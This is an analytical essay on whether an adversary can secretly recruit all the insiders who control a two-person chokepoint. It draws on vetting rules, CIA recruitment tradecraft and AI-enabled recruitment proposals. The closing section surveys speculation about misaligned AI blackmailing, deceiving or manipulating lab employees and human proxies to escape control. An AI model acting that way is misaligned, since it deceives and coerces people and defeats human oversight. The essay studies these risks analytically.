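# Can an Adversary Safely Approach Every Insider Who Controls a Chokepoint?

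## Two-person control, cleared staff and how recruiters work

Some facilities have a critical control that opens only when two operators act together, with two keys, two codes or two approvals. An outsider who cannot force a way in needs both operators, so somebody must ask each of them to help. Either may refuse, and may also report the request to the security office, in which case the outsider has probably lost both. The question is whether an adversary can ask both operators without being exposed, and whether new technology has changed the answer.

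Such a control is a chokepoint, a facility or control that an adversary must get through and where a few people can stop it. Its controllers are the people whose action or consent it requires. The adversary may be a foreign state, a criminal group or, in discussions of AI risk, a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

### What the second person is for

Two-person control is the rule that a critical act needs two authorised people, as in films where two officers turn their keys to launch a missile. In *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, Robert Pedersen (2017) traces the rule to the protection of money. He finds it in use today in banking, computing, aviation, casinos and biosecurity, as well as in nuclear weapons. In his account, the core of the rule is that nobody can reach the asset alone.

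The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *two-person control* as continuous watch over material by at least two authorised people, each able to spot an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task at hand. The second person is therefore there to detect misuse as well as to help carry out the task. Requiring both people to understand the task guards against an adversary who would fool the second operator instead of recruiting him.

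Two-person control does not stop two operators who have agreed to break the rules together. NIST acknowledges this limit in a related control, separation of duties, which divides a sensitive job among several people. Its text, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, credits the measure with reducing abuse that occurs "without collusion". For two-person approval of computer commands, NIST suggests that organisations rotate the duty to make collusion harder, according to the copy in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. An adversary who has corrupted two particular people then can't count on them being on the same shift.

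Designers who rely on the two-person rule assume that two corrupt people in the right two positions are much rarer than one. This is partly a matter of chance, and partly because a corrupt insider who wants a partner has to sound out a colleague, who may report him. An outside recruiter can take on that risk instead. He can approach the two operators separately, and neither needs to know about the other until late in the plan, but he has to ask twice, and either operator may report him.

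In its 2020 guide on insider threats, the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, counts both cooperation between insiders and cooperation with an outside adversary as collusion. It warns that outsiders may recruit or coerce staff for their access, authority or knowledge.

Coercion is a different problem from recruitment, and it has defeated two-person control before. Pedersen opens with two robberies. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, an employee told the robbers which two guards held the keys and combinations to the vault, and the robbers poured a flammable liquid over both until they gave in. In Belfast in 2004, a gang took hostages from the households of two Northern Bank officials, who then emptied the vault for the gang. Neither gang had to persuade both keyholders to betray their employer. But violence of this kind is over in a day or two, and the robbers could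 accept that the police would hear of it soon afterwards. A recruiter needs secrecy from the first approach until the act itself, which may be months later.

### What vetting and reliability programmes check

The people who control a serious chokepoint are usually cleared insiders, employees whom the authorities have vetted and trusted with secrets or critical controls. Some must also pass a reliability programme, which keeps checking them while they hold the job. For US nuclear weapons work, the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) covers people with access to nuclear explosives or the most dangerous quantities of weapons-usable material, people who guard or transport them, and people who know where the transport protection is weak.

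As of August 2026, the Department of Energy's *General requirements for HRP certification* requires a "Q" clearance, the Department's high-level access authorisation. Each year the employee also undergoes a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a personnel security review, with random drug and alcohol tests at least once every twelve months. Designated posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. A psychologist interviews every employee annually and repeats the written test every third year. Officials must resolve any remaining doubt about a person against that person.

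(The rules came close to acquiring an expiry date. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have ended them in July 2031 unless the Department extended them. The Department withdrew that measure on 9 July 2026 after adverse comments, though Foley &amp; Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that a companion proposal survives.)

Most of these checks look for impairment, such as illness, alcohol or drug use, or an inability to cope with stress. Only the counterintelligence evaluation directly addresses the possibility that someone has compromised the employee. But the warning signs that supervisors must report include recurring financial irresponsibility, deceitful behaviour and hostility towards authority, which would also interest a recruiter. Certified staff must also report any behaviour in one another that could raise a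 doubt about reliability. The programme probably makes controllers harder to recruit than the average employee, but we can't tell from the rules how much harder.

### What cleared staff must report

A separate duty affects the recruiter more directly. *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, imposes it on everyone with access to classified information or in a sensitive position. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) extends it to contractors' cleared employees.

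Staff must report, among other things, any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreign national, in person or online, that involves an exchange of personal information. Casual public contact is exempt. People with clearances, including the "Q" holders in the reliability programme, must report attempts to elicit protected information from them, or to coerce or entice them into revealing it. An employee who fails to report can lose the clearance. Agencies must brief staff on these rules when they join and every year afterwards, and ODNI's *SEAD 3 Toolkit* supplies office posters on approaches in person and through false social media contacts.

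The directive's wording leaves a gap that matters for protecting a chokepoint. The clause on enticement concerns attempts to obtain *information*, so it does not cover a stranger who asks an operator to turn a key or stay home on a certain day. The clause on foreign intelligence contacts would cover such a request, but only if the operator knows or suspects that foreign intelligence is behind it, and an adversary with a convincing false identity may never give him reason to. Most operators would surely see that a request to misuse a critical control is worth reporting. ODNI also lets agency heads require more than the directive does, so an agency that runs a chokepoint could close the gap by adding a sentence to its own rules.

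### The recruitment cycle

Intelligence services have long experience of asking people to betray an employer, and they make the request late in the recruitment process. Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, describes the recruitment cycle that the agency teaches. Case officers, the intelligence officers who recruit and direct secret sources, carry it out.

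1. Spotting. The officer identifies people who could supply what the service needs. A service that wants a country's secrets can choose among many such people, whereas one that wants a particular control open has only the names on its roster.
2. Assessing. The officer checks that the person really has the access, and begins to judge motives, weak points and suitability.
3. Developing. The officer builds a relationship, partly to go on assessing and partly to see how the person responds to small requests before a large one.
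4. Pitching. The officer asks the person to work secretly for the outside party. Burkett calls this stage simply the recruitment; the request itself is the pitch.
5. Handling. The officer trains the new source, sets tasks and collects the results, while trying to keep both of them from discovery.
6. Ending. The officer passes the source to a colleague or breaks off contact.

Half of the recruitment cycle comes before the pitch. This is partly because a service does not want a useless source, and partly for safety, since the officer should have a fair idea of the answer before he asks. Target assessment is the forecast of whether a person has the access and is likely to say yes. An officer who makes a cold pitch, to somebody with whom he has built no relationship, misses most of what he would have learned in the developing stage.

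This caution predates the CIA. Burkett reprints advice that the agency's wartime forerunner, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), gave its recruiters in 1942. They were to gather full information about a person before any approach, test the person's reactions thoroughly before coming into the open, and leave themselves a way out, since the OSS expected some people to refuse.

Some spies volunteer. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who betrayed much of the agency's network in the Soviet Union, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered his services. A volunteer like Ames takes the risk of making the first approach himself, but an adversary who needs two particular operators can hardly wait for both to volunteer.

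### Why people agree: MICE and RASCLS

An officer's theory of why people spy shapes what he looks for when assessing a potential recruit. The traditional theory is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or other coercion) and ego. Burkett cites a study of Americans caught spying, in which money was the stated motive of 47 percent of those active in the first three decades after 1947 and 74 percent of those who came to light in the 1980s. These figures are a weak guide to why undetected spies agreed, because they come from spies who were caught and explained themselves afterwards. Burkett says CIA training discourages coercion because a coerced source is resentful and does only enough to avoid punishment.

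His main complaint about MICE is that it teaches officers to look for a flaw and use it as leverage. Ames asked for $50,000 in what he meant to be a single exchange. Victor Cherkashin, the Soviet officer who met him, paid, made no threats, and talked about keeping him safe. Ames then wrote out the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Greed explains why he came to the embassy, but it does not really explain why he gave up those names.

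Burkett would replace MICE with RASCLS, six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to return favours (reciprocation), defer to those who seem to hold power (authority), and value what may soon be unavailable (scarcity). They also like to act consistently with what they have already said or done (commitment and consistency), agree more readily with people they like (liking), and follow what others do (social proof).

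Which of the two theories is right matters for vetting. The debts and grievances on a supervisor's list of warning signs are MICE vulnerabilities. If Burkett is right, a solvent and contented operator may also be open to recruitment, through a friendship that no annual review of his finances or drinking would reveal, and the duty to report foreign contacts then protects more than the medical assessment does. But Burkett is more confident than his evidence justifies. Cialdini's experiments concern everyday compliance, and one of Burkett's illustrations is a Boy Scout selling chocolate bars. His espionage cases are famous ones that he reinterprets using the theory. Neither the experiments nor the cases show how often recruiters succeed when they ask vetted people to commit a serious crime.

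### The three outcomes of a pitch

The target may accept, may refuse and tell nobody, or may report the approach.

An insider who accepts a recruiter's offer has his own reason to keep it secret, because disclosure would now ruin them both. He may lose his nerve later, but for the moment the recruiter is safer than before making the offer.

If a target refuses but doesn't report the approach, the recruiter loses a controller but stays hidden. At a two-person chokepoint, that loss is enough to block the plan. The target may keep quiet because he is embarrassed, dislikes investigators or, after a few weeks, doesn't want to admit that he should have spoken up sooner. He can still change his mind, so the recruiter remains at risk of exposure.

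A report exposes the recruiter at once because it tells people whose job is to act on it what the target knows. ODNI specifies that a report of attempted enticement should include, where the employee has them, the dates, the names of those involved, the method of contact, the electronic address and the kind of information the person was after. Agency heads must analyse such reports and share them, as appropriate, with counterintelligence and law enforcement officials. Those officials can warn the other operator or look for the same address in other people's messages. If the other operator has already accepted the recruiter's offer, he is now at risk of being caught too, because investigators know that somebody wants that control and will closely examine everyone near it.

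The recruiter may not know whether the person approached has refused, reported the approach or accepted. Silence can follow a refusal or a report, and a person who has gone to the authorities may pretend to accept on their instructions. A legal duty to report does not determine the share of people who do report, known as the reporting rate.

Pitch risk is the chance that an approach exposes the recruiter, multiplied by the harm that exposure would do. He can reduce it by choosing people who will not report him, or by making a report less harmful, but there is disagreement over how far either method can reduce the risk when several people guard the same chokepoint. One view is that exposure is a lasting limit on recruitment, because even careful assessment leaves some chance of a report, and a single report can ruin the approach to everyone else at the chokepoint. The other view is that this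 limit disappears, because rich personal data now lets an adversary identify willing people, and cheap contact through deniable channels, such as false online profiles, means a report does him little harm.

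## The case that fear of exposure limits recruiting a group

The belief that fear of exposure limits recruitment rests mostly on the experience of officers who worked in person, usually out of an embassy. They write about single targets, so applying their lessons to a group of controllers requires an inference, though a fairly simple one. If a service needs months to make one approach safe, a second approach at the same facility is even riskier, because the service now has a recruit there to lose.

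### What exposure cost in Moscow and Paris

In May 2013 the FSB, Russia's internal security agency, seized an American diplomat, Ryan Fogle, as he went to meet a Russian counterterrorism officer. The FSB said Fogle was trying to recruit the officer for the CIA. The officer himself appears to have knocked Fogle to the ground (Ditrych 2013). State television showed the footage repeatedly, and Russia expelled Fogle.

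A government that discovers a foreign recruiter can quietly send him home or expose him publicly. As Ditrych points out, it can also let him think he has succeeded while it takes his money, studies his methods and feeds him false information. For a recruiter who needs several people, this deception may be worse than arrest, because he will approach the next controller believing he has already recruited the first.

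France once did this to the CIA. According to the Taipei Times (2003), which drew on a history of the French counterespionage service, an adviser to the prime minister named Plagnol had been meeting a woman for lunch who claimed to run an American trade foundation. The head of counterespionage told him that she was a spy, and a month later asked him to start giving her false information. Plagnol did so until December 1993, when France had what it wanted from the world trade talks. He had not reported her, and says he had no idea that the CIA would care about what he told her. A long recruitment gives investigators time to notice the recruiter, even if the target never reports the contact.

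The Paris operation became public in February 1995, when France accused five Americans of spying and, according to the Independent, of trying to recruit French officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Downplayed by CIA, Paris Incident Has Wide Impact* (1995) reports that the French identified one part-time contractor and, by following her, linked her to four CIA officers at the embassy. The CIA then suspended virtually all its operations in France, and its inspector general opened an inquiry. Sources told the paper that France might also have shared what it knew with Germany and Italy. In a news report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US official expected serious intelligence cooperation with France to take several years to recover.

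Once investigators identify an officer, they will naturally suspect anyone he has been meeting, and they can connect one approach with another. According to The Moscow Times (2013), a man presented on Russian television as an FSB officer said that his service had watched the CIA try to recruit Russian security staff for two years, and that Russia had expelled another CIA officer that January. SBS reported that the FSB also said it had warned the CIA's Moscow chief about such approaches in 2011. The FSB had strong reason to exaggerate how much it knew. Still, several approaches to one organisation are easier to recognise as a campaign than several approaches to unrelated people.

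The damage from exposure varied a good deal with politics. Ditrych thinks the Kremlin chose publicity partly to impress Russians and partly to humiliate Washington, when it could have sent Fogle home quietly. The exposed service also had an embassy, a staff and other operations to protect, and an adversary with nothing in the country would lose much less.

### When the CIA refused a volunteer

Fear of such losses has held officers back even from people who came to them. In *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, Barry Royden (2003) draws on the CIA's own files to describe how Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, handed a note to the agency's Moscow chief at a petrol station in January 1977. Headquarters forbade a reply because the KGB, the Soviet security service, often sent out false volunteers, known as dangles, to identify CIA officers and have them expelled. Tolkachev tried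 twice more in February, then in May and in December, when he enclosed two pages of intelligence.

Headquarters still refused, deciding that it "could not afford to lose another officer in Moscow". The Soviets had expelled an American official the week before, and the CIA had been forced to send two case officers home the previous year. An officer finally spoke to Tolkachev by telephone in March 1978 and met him on New Year's Day 1979. American military officials later said his information had saved them up to five years of research and development.

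So the CIA kept one of its best sources waiting for fourteen months, although he had volunteered. This is stronger evidence than the Fogle affair that fear of exposure shapes what a service does, because here the fear nearly made the agency lose something it badly wanted. However, much of the fear arose because the CIA had few officers in Moscow and could not easily replace them.

### Small steps before the request

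In a memoir extract published by CrimeReads, Douglas London, who spent 34 years running agents for the CIA, describes how an officer keeps the risk down. In 1986 he was cultivating an official in the Middle East whom he calls Bilal. They met first at Bilal's office, then sometimes for lunch, and eventually every week at his house in the evening. It took Bilal several meetings to make even a mild criticism of his countrymen, weeks to admit that they mistreated his minority group, and longer to admit how much he resented it.

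London tested Bilal throughout, and Bilal tested London's discretion. London hinted at his real purpose, but with "nothing from which I couldn't mount an expeditious if dubious retreat". At each step Bilal could go a little further than a loyal official would, or hold back. If he had held back, London could have stopped, and Bilal would have had little to report except that a diplomat was talkative. By the time London made the pitch, he had months of evidence about how Bilal would answer, and Bilal agreed after some hard questions.

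This method is slow, and it works best for an officer who is free to give up on people. London warns that pursuing someone who will never agree takes time away from those who might. He could have dropped Bilal and tried another official. But a recruiter who needs one particular operator has to keep trying that operator or abandon the plan.

Bilal asked London what other spies the CIA had in his country, as proof that the agency was competent, and London refused to tell him. A recruiter who already has one operator on his side likewise can't reassure a second by naming the first. London also says that people expect the CIA to ask them to sabotage equipment or break into safes, when it wants its agents to do nothing outside their usual routine. Misusing a critical control is about as far from routine as an employee can get, so an adversary would be asking more of an operator than London asked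 of Bilal.

London is describing one of his own successes, and other recruitments have been faster. SPYSCAPE's *CIA Recruiter Douglas London* describes how he won over an al-Qaeda associate in the 24 hours he had. But that man's alternative was prison, which gave London leverage that an outsider would not normally have over a cleared employee.

### Were all the important Soviet sources volunteers?

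If fear of exposure limits recruitment, intelligence services should get their best sources from people who volunteer. In *A New Clandestine Service*, former CIA case officer Reuel Marc Gerecht reports that, according to veterans of the agency's Soviet-bloc division, every important Soviet source the CIA had in the Cold War was a walk-in. Burton Gerber, a former head of that division, told him that the few Soviets whom officers did recruit had never been valuable.

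Gerecht concedes that outsiders can hardly check this, because few of them have seen the files. He relied on what colleagues told him, and used it to argue for tearing down and rebuilding the service. Gerber's remark is stronger evidence than the rest, since he had no obvious reason to belittle his own division. Royden, who had access to the files, says only that "many" of the CIA's best agents were volunteers. The line between volunteers and recruits is also unclear. By Gerecht's account, officers sometimes persuaded would-be defectors to stay at home and spy, which is surely a kind of recruitment.

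Even if the claim is true, fear of exposure may not be the main reason for it. Most of Gerecht's complaints are about poor access to targets, which would keep recruitment low even if officers were not afraid. An officer posing as a diplomat could call only on officials whose work matched his supposed job, and real diplomats objected when he approached others. If his counterpart at the ministry was loyal, he had few other people to try. One senior officer advised sitting in cafés near the ministries and hoping to meet somebody. Most officers seldom saw a Soviet official.

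Gerecht also describes station chiefs who dreaded expulsion, partly because living abroad was their one chance to save money, and who discouraged work that might annoy the local security service. Yet he says that in some poor countries, officers could announce that they were from the CIA and people would line up. The risk of making a pitch seems to have mattered most with well-guarded targets, which were also the hardest to reach, so we can't tell from his account how much risk limited recruiting and how much poor access did.

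Gerecht thinks an officer has almost no chance of finding a willing spy in the one office he happens to be able to visit, and a recruiter who needs the particular people who control a chokepoint is in much the same position. Being able to reach anyone online removes a large part of the obstacle if the real difficulty was meeting people, but it helps less if the difficulty was fear of being reported.

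### Signs that are costly to fake

Scholars of secret organisations have a theory of why recruiters are cautious. *The recruiter's dilemma* (Hegghammer, 2013) applies it to al-Qaeda's branch in Saudi Arabia, which recruited under heavy police pressure between 2002 and 2006. A recruiter wants people who are willing, loyal and careful, but he can't observe those qualities, so he looks for outward signs of them. Informers copy these signs, so he has to rely on ones that a genuine recruit can give but that an impostor would lose more by faking than he would gain from the recruiter's trust.

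Praise for Osama bin Laden didn't show that a volunteer was trustworthy, because anyone could offer it. Experience of a foreign war was a much better sign, since it had cost the volunteer money and exposed him to danger, and other veterans could check his stories. At least 38 of the 69 best-known members had such experience. Recruiters met candidates at private gatherings, drew them into conversation about the wars, and accepted some newcomers on a veteran's word. They then gave recruits tasks that an informer would be reluctant to perform, ones that would get them into trouble with the police.

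Hegghammer found no evidence that the group recruited anyone over the internet, although it published a great deal there. Its leaders even apologised to people who had offered to join online. He attributes this to how easy it is to say something online. The explanation is plausible, but he had no first-hand account from a recruiter and relied largely on the group's own propaganda, which was unlikely to reveal a working recruitment channel. He also studied only one group, two decades ago.

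An adversary who tries to recruit controllers must fear a loyal employee who pretends to be tempted. CIA headquarters faced a similar problem when Tolkachev volunteered, and its response fits the theory. Before risking a meeting with him, it apparently wanted material whose loss would do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, presumably because the KGB would not let a false volunteer give that away.

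It is hard to get a sign that good at a chokepoint. An operator could prove he was willing by seriously breaking the rules, but somebody might notice. Vetting makes the recruiter's job harder, because controllers keep their jobs by proving year after year that they are reliable, and most of the signs they give show loyalty to their employer. Most controllers would also need a lot of persuading, and Hegghammer says in a footnote that a recruit who does is by definition untrustworthy.

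### Finding a partner without alerting the wrong person

The sociologist Diego Gambetta asks in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) how criminals find one another. His publisher, Princeton University Press, explains that criminals can't advertise and that no official body certifies them as dependable. A criminal who approaches a stranger may be talking to a police officer.

Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2010) explains some of the solutions. Criminals spend time in places that law-abiding people avoid, so anyone they meet there is more likely to be a criminal. They also value time in prison as a credential, because talk alone proves little and a third party can confirm a prison term. In a passage reproduced in kottke.org's *Criminal ISO other criminals*, Gambetta quotes Joseph Pistone, the FBI agent who infiltrated two New York mafia families, on how everyone in the mafia is suspect until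 he proves himself. Pistone evidently did prove himself, so even criminals with strong reasons to be careful can fail to spot an impostor.

Criminals can also deter each other from betrayal. Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) summarises an idea from Gambetta and the economist Thomas Schelling. If two partners each know about a violent act by the other, each can threaten to reveal it, so both have a reason to stay loyal. These threats help enforce agreements, as courts and contracts do in honest business.

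Hardly any of this helps a recruiter at a chokepoint. Vetted operators have no disreputable bar where the corruptible ones gather, and few of them will have been to prison. Shared guilt can hold a conspiracy together, but only after both sides have done something compromising. Whoever goes first is the only one at risk until the other follows. If the recruiter goes first, he still has to make a pitch to someone who may report it.

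### Why a group is harder than one person

A recruiter learns little about one operator by assessing another. Months of evenings with Bilal would not have shown London whether the man at the next desk was willing. The recruiter must therefore assess each operator separately, and in that time someone may notice him or an earlier recruit may lose his nerve. Using several officers at once would save time but give investigators more people to find.

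The recruiter also has more to lose as the plan advances. If the first operator he approaches reports him, he loses that operator and probably the chokepoint, but if the last one does, he also loses everyone he has already won over. Pitch risk is therefore highest for the final pitch, even if the last operator is no more likely to report than the first. And if the first operator is only pretending to cooperate, as Plagnol was, investigators can watch the recruiter approach the others.

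A reasonable objection is that a recruited operator knows his colleagues far better than any outsider does and could vouch for one of them, as veterans vouched for newcomers in Saudi Arabia. That would shorten the second assessment. But it helps only if he can judge whether a friend would commit a serious crime, and a good colleague can't always do that. If he sounds out the friend himself, he takes over the risk that the friend will report the approach. Spy rings have existed inside single organisations, so these difficulties can clearly be overcome in some cases.

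### What would have to be true for the view to fail

The view would fail if an adversary could tell from a distance who would accept, or at least who would keep quiet, because he would then not need London's months of small tests. Forecasts that are usually right would not be enough, since he needs every controller and a single report may stop him. His forecasts would also have to stay accurate when a loyal employee deliberately gives false signs.

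The limit would also fail if insiders rarely reported approaches or if their reports did no harm. Reports can do two kinds of harm, which nearly always occurred together in the Cold War. The first is to the recruiter, who loses an officer, a network or good relations with another country. A recruiter whom nobody can identify may avoid all of these losses. The second is to the plan, because the people who run the chokepoint now know that somebody wants it and can warn staff, change the roster or add a third approval. Anonymity does not prevent this second harm, so it would defeat the limit only if the organisation also ignored the report, failed to connect it with other approaches, or responded too slowly.

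The adversary's remaining option would be to approach every controller within a day or two and have them act at once. A report might then arrive too late to matter. But he would have to give up nearly everything that made London's pitch to Bilal safe, and persuade vetted people he had only just met to commit a serious crime.

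## The case that personal data and cheap contact remove the limit

Douglas London needed months with Bilal because he had to do the work in person. He learned what Bilal thought by talking to him, he could cultivate only a few officials at once, and he risked being identified throughout. An adversary who works through software may be able to avoid these problems. If so, Cold War officers were cautious because of the tools they had, and we can infer little from their caution about what a recruiter could attempt now.

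The fullest statement of this view is *The Digital Case Officer*, which the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, released in September 2025. SCSP held workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry, and looked one to three years ahead. The paper is a work of advocacy that urges American agencies to adopt AI for recruiting foreign sources and warns that agencies which hold back will fall behind their rivals.

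### What the digital case officer would do

SCSP describes how software would carry out each stage of the recruitment cycle. It would search public, commercial and leaked data for people with useful access, rank them, and draw up a psychological profile of each. It would then start a conversation under a false identity and keep it going for months while holding hundreds of others. Finally, it would fit the pitch to the person's motives. The boldest passages describe what might be possible "if technology were the only limit", so they are closer to speculation than to a forecast.

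SCSP illustrates the idea with a fictional day in the life of a case officer in 2028, written by a language model. The officer's AI system, MARA, picks out a disaffected researcher in a foreign ministry. With the officer's permission, it chats with the researcher on a technical message board, and after about a week the researcher offers a secure way to stay in touch. The officer then takes over and arranges to meet in person.

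The story is not evidence that the method works, because a fictional target can be as receptive as the plot requires. The officer is oddly cautious about approaching a second person. When MARA suggests one of the researcher's colleagues as another way in, the officer allows some profiling but postpones any contact. By evening MARA has found signs that a hostile AI may be at work in the researcher's online presence, and the story ends before anyone learns what those signs mean.

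SCSP does not think software can do the whole job. It writes that winning the trust of somebody who is about to betray his country is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform". Yet it also lists building trust among the things AI can do, and describes targets who come to see the AI as an unusually understanding friend. These positions are hard to reconcile, and SCSP offers no test to decide between them. It would also require a human officer to approve every recruitment, but that rule is for American agencies, and a less scrupulous adversary could ignore it.

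### Four separate claims

The view combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Data replaces slow assessment.
- Software makes each approach nearly free.
- A false identity leaves no officer to arrest.
- An innocuous opening gives the target nothing to report.

Good data and innocuous openings would make an adversary less likely to be exposed, and cheap software and false identities would mean he lost less if he were. With perfect data he would hardly need the other three, because he would never approach anyone who might report him. He could also manage with poor data if reports did him no harm.

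### Data in place of slow assessment

An officer learns the most about a target in the developing stage, when the target can also learn about him. With enough data, an adversary could learn much of this before making contact, and the target would have no chance to notice. The adversary could also study every controller at once.

Even an accurate profile would help less at a chokepoint than in SCSP's examples. SCSP imagines software searching online groups for "those few receptive souls" whom officers would never have found. Good data is very useful when a handful of willing people are hidden among thousands. At a chokepoint, the adversary needs specific people. If an accurate profile shows that one of them is loyal, he can avoid a dangerous pitch, but he still lacks the second key.

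A defender of the view could reply that the adversary may have several chokepoints to choose from. If a dozen facilities would serve his purpose, he could look for one where every controller seemed approachable. Whether such a place exists depends on how common approachable people are among vetted staff. Employers can search for them too. SCSP expects rival services to run the same kind of analysis on their own cleared staff to find the weak points before an outsider does.

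### Approaches that cost almost nothing

London had to choose which officials to spend his time on, whereas only computing power would limit how many people SCSP's system could cultivate.

When an adversary must recruit several insiders, working on them in parallel matters more than saving money. Software could cultivate two operators over the same months and pitch neither until both seemed ready. This would shorten the most dangerous period, between the first pitch and the last, and it is this view's best answer to the difficulty of recruiting a group.

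But a cheap message can still be very risky to send, because one operator who reports it can stop the whole plan. A fraudster who writes to a million people can ignore complaints, since he needs only a few victims and the people who complain seldom reach the others in time. SCSP suggests that when an approach fails, the software could try a different angle with "the next candidate", but at a two-person control there may be no one else to try.

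### No officer to arrest

When the FSB caught Ryan Fogle, a diplomat, it could show him on television. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, writes that when a security service catches an officer, the host country normally expels the officer at best, the source goes to prison at the very least, and the political damage spreads to other operations. If an adversary operates a false identity from abroad, the host country has nobody to expel. SCSP adds that officers may have little choice but to work this way, because cameras, phones and stored records have made the classic methods "untenably risky".

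Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, suggests a use of AI in which this protection would clearly help. Most people who walk in and offer to spy are useless or dangerous, he writes, so an AI could handle the first contact and no officer would have to meet a false volunteer. The CIA might have answered Tolkachev much sooner if it could have done so without risking an officer.

A false identity protects the sender, but an insider who reports the contact still alerts the facility to the plan. Online contact also leaves better evidence. Bilal could have given investigators only his recollection of some dinners, while an operator who has exchanged messages for months can hand over all of them. The false identity also stops protecting the sender if he ever meets the insider. In SCSP's story, the officer meets the researcher in person soon after the online chat, and from then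 on the officer can be arrested.

### Nothing to report

MARA's first messages test how receptive the researcher is "without revealing intent". London did much the same with Bilal, so the method is old. But Bilal knew he was talking to an American diplomat, while someone using a false identity can pose as a fellow countryman in the same line of work. An American operator who discusses work online with someone he takes for another American has no obvious duty under the federal rules to report it. If nothing comes of the conversation, he may never know that anyone was testing him.

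This is probably the strongest of the four claims, but it holds only until the adversary has to tell the operator what to do with his key. That request is unavoidable, and it is a pitch even after months of pleasant contact. The operator's early answers are also weak evidence that he would agree. Complaining online about a manager is no sign that he would commit a serious crime. An investigator can also complain just as convincingly, which is why Al-Qaeda's Saudi recruiters distrusted online enthusiasm.

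The adversary could avoid the pitch by deceiving the operator about what his own action would do. The two-person rule is meant to prevent this kind of deception as well as recruitment.

### Why Mulligan expects people to trust screens less

Mulligan agrees with SCSP that AI will make recruiters more persuasive. He notes that models already rival people at persuasion in narrow settings. He would have case officers consult a model before a meeting to learn how best to talk to a particular source and which objections to expect, but the officer would still go to the meeting.

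Mulligan argues that AI will make meeting in person more valuable. Suppose Diane wants to know whether a statement is true, and somebody tells her something relevant. What she hears mixes evidence with pure persuasion, and she can't separate the two. The larger the share of persuasion, the less she should change her mind, because she might have found the speaker just as convincing if he had been wrong. AI will make expertly tailored messages and convincing fakes of voices and faces common, so people should discount whatever reaches them through a screen.

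A corrupt operator must trust that the stranger contacting him will pay, can keep a secret, and is not an investigator. If Mulligan is right, cheap contact will become less useful for winning that trust as more people use it.

However, operators may not be as rational as Diane. Mulligan describes how people ought to respond, and his own examples include deepfake frauds that fooled sophisticated businesses. He also considers only the collection of secrets and sets covert action aside, although asking an operator to misuse a control is more like sabotage than like passing documents. So his argument gives a reason to doubt that online recruitment will keep getting easier, but it doesn't show that vetted staff are suspicious enough.

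SCSP and Mulligan do agree that meetings are becoming more dangerous, because AI lets a security service pick out the few suspicious movements in a mass of camera footage. If they are right, and Mulligan is also right about trust, a careful operator will distrust remote contact, which is safer for a human recruiter, and investigators will be watching for the in-person meetings he would trust.

### How far writers on AI risk have gone

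A misaligned AI has no body, so it can't offer the meeting that Mulligan values. Writers on AI risk have nevertheless assumed for years that such a system could find human helpers. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, an online discussion post, recounts an early scenario by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the AI needs at least one person on the internet who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the milder point that an AI may not need a physical presence because people already do plenty of things on behalf of others they have never met. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another online post, imagines an AI taking power through "a portfolio of human proxies". It also includes an objection from the author's friend that people, unlike software, adapt to a new trick and push back.

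In all of these arguments, the AI can choose its helpers. With billions of people online, it would be surprising if nobody took the money.

AI agents can already hire strangers to carry out physical tasks through RentAHuman, a marketplace studied in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Workers there can't tell whether their employer is a person or a program, and some may assist a fraud without realising it. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), AI agents could commit physical crimes through such workers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of what AI agents can do, reports that agents can also buy access that depends on a person's identity, though it found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking human workers.

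The AI could in principle hire a stranger to go to a meeting on its behalf. But the authorities would then have somebody to arrest again, and he would have much less reason than a case officer to protect his employer. He would also have to gain an operator's confidence over many weeks, which is hard to do without learning what the job is.

Holden Karnofsky comes closest to discussing particular people, in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposes that hundreds of millions of AI copies are working together against humanity. They might win allies through deception, blackmail, or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. They might also threaten "key humans", such as political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs, to make them cooperate. Karnofsky presents this as speculation, and his AIs can use different combinations of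 methods, so they don't need any one person's help.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers a misaligned system inside the company that built it. The system might blackmail an employee, convince him that it deserves its freedom, or promise him a huge reward, which the paper suggests "a small fraction" of staff might accept. It would need no false identity or excuse for getting in touch, because employees talk to it all day, and its manipulation might look just like help. But the company owns the channel, can monitor it, and knows which system to shut down if somebody complains. A small fraction of a large staff would be enough if the system could use any of them, but would be little help if it needed two particular people.

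*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes five scenarios in which an AI talks someone at an AI company into a dangerous decision. Most centre on a single decision-maker, such as a chief executive or a security analyst. Eight researchers ranked the scenarios by risk and disagreed so widely that almost every scenario received every rank. Those who gave low estimates tended to stress the obstacles, including monitoring and the difficulty of coordinating a long campaign. Those who gave high estimates seemed to assume that the AI had already overcome those obstacles.

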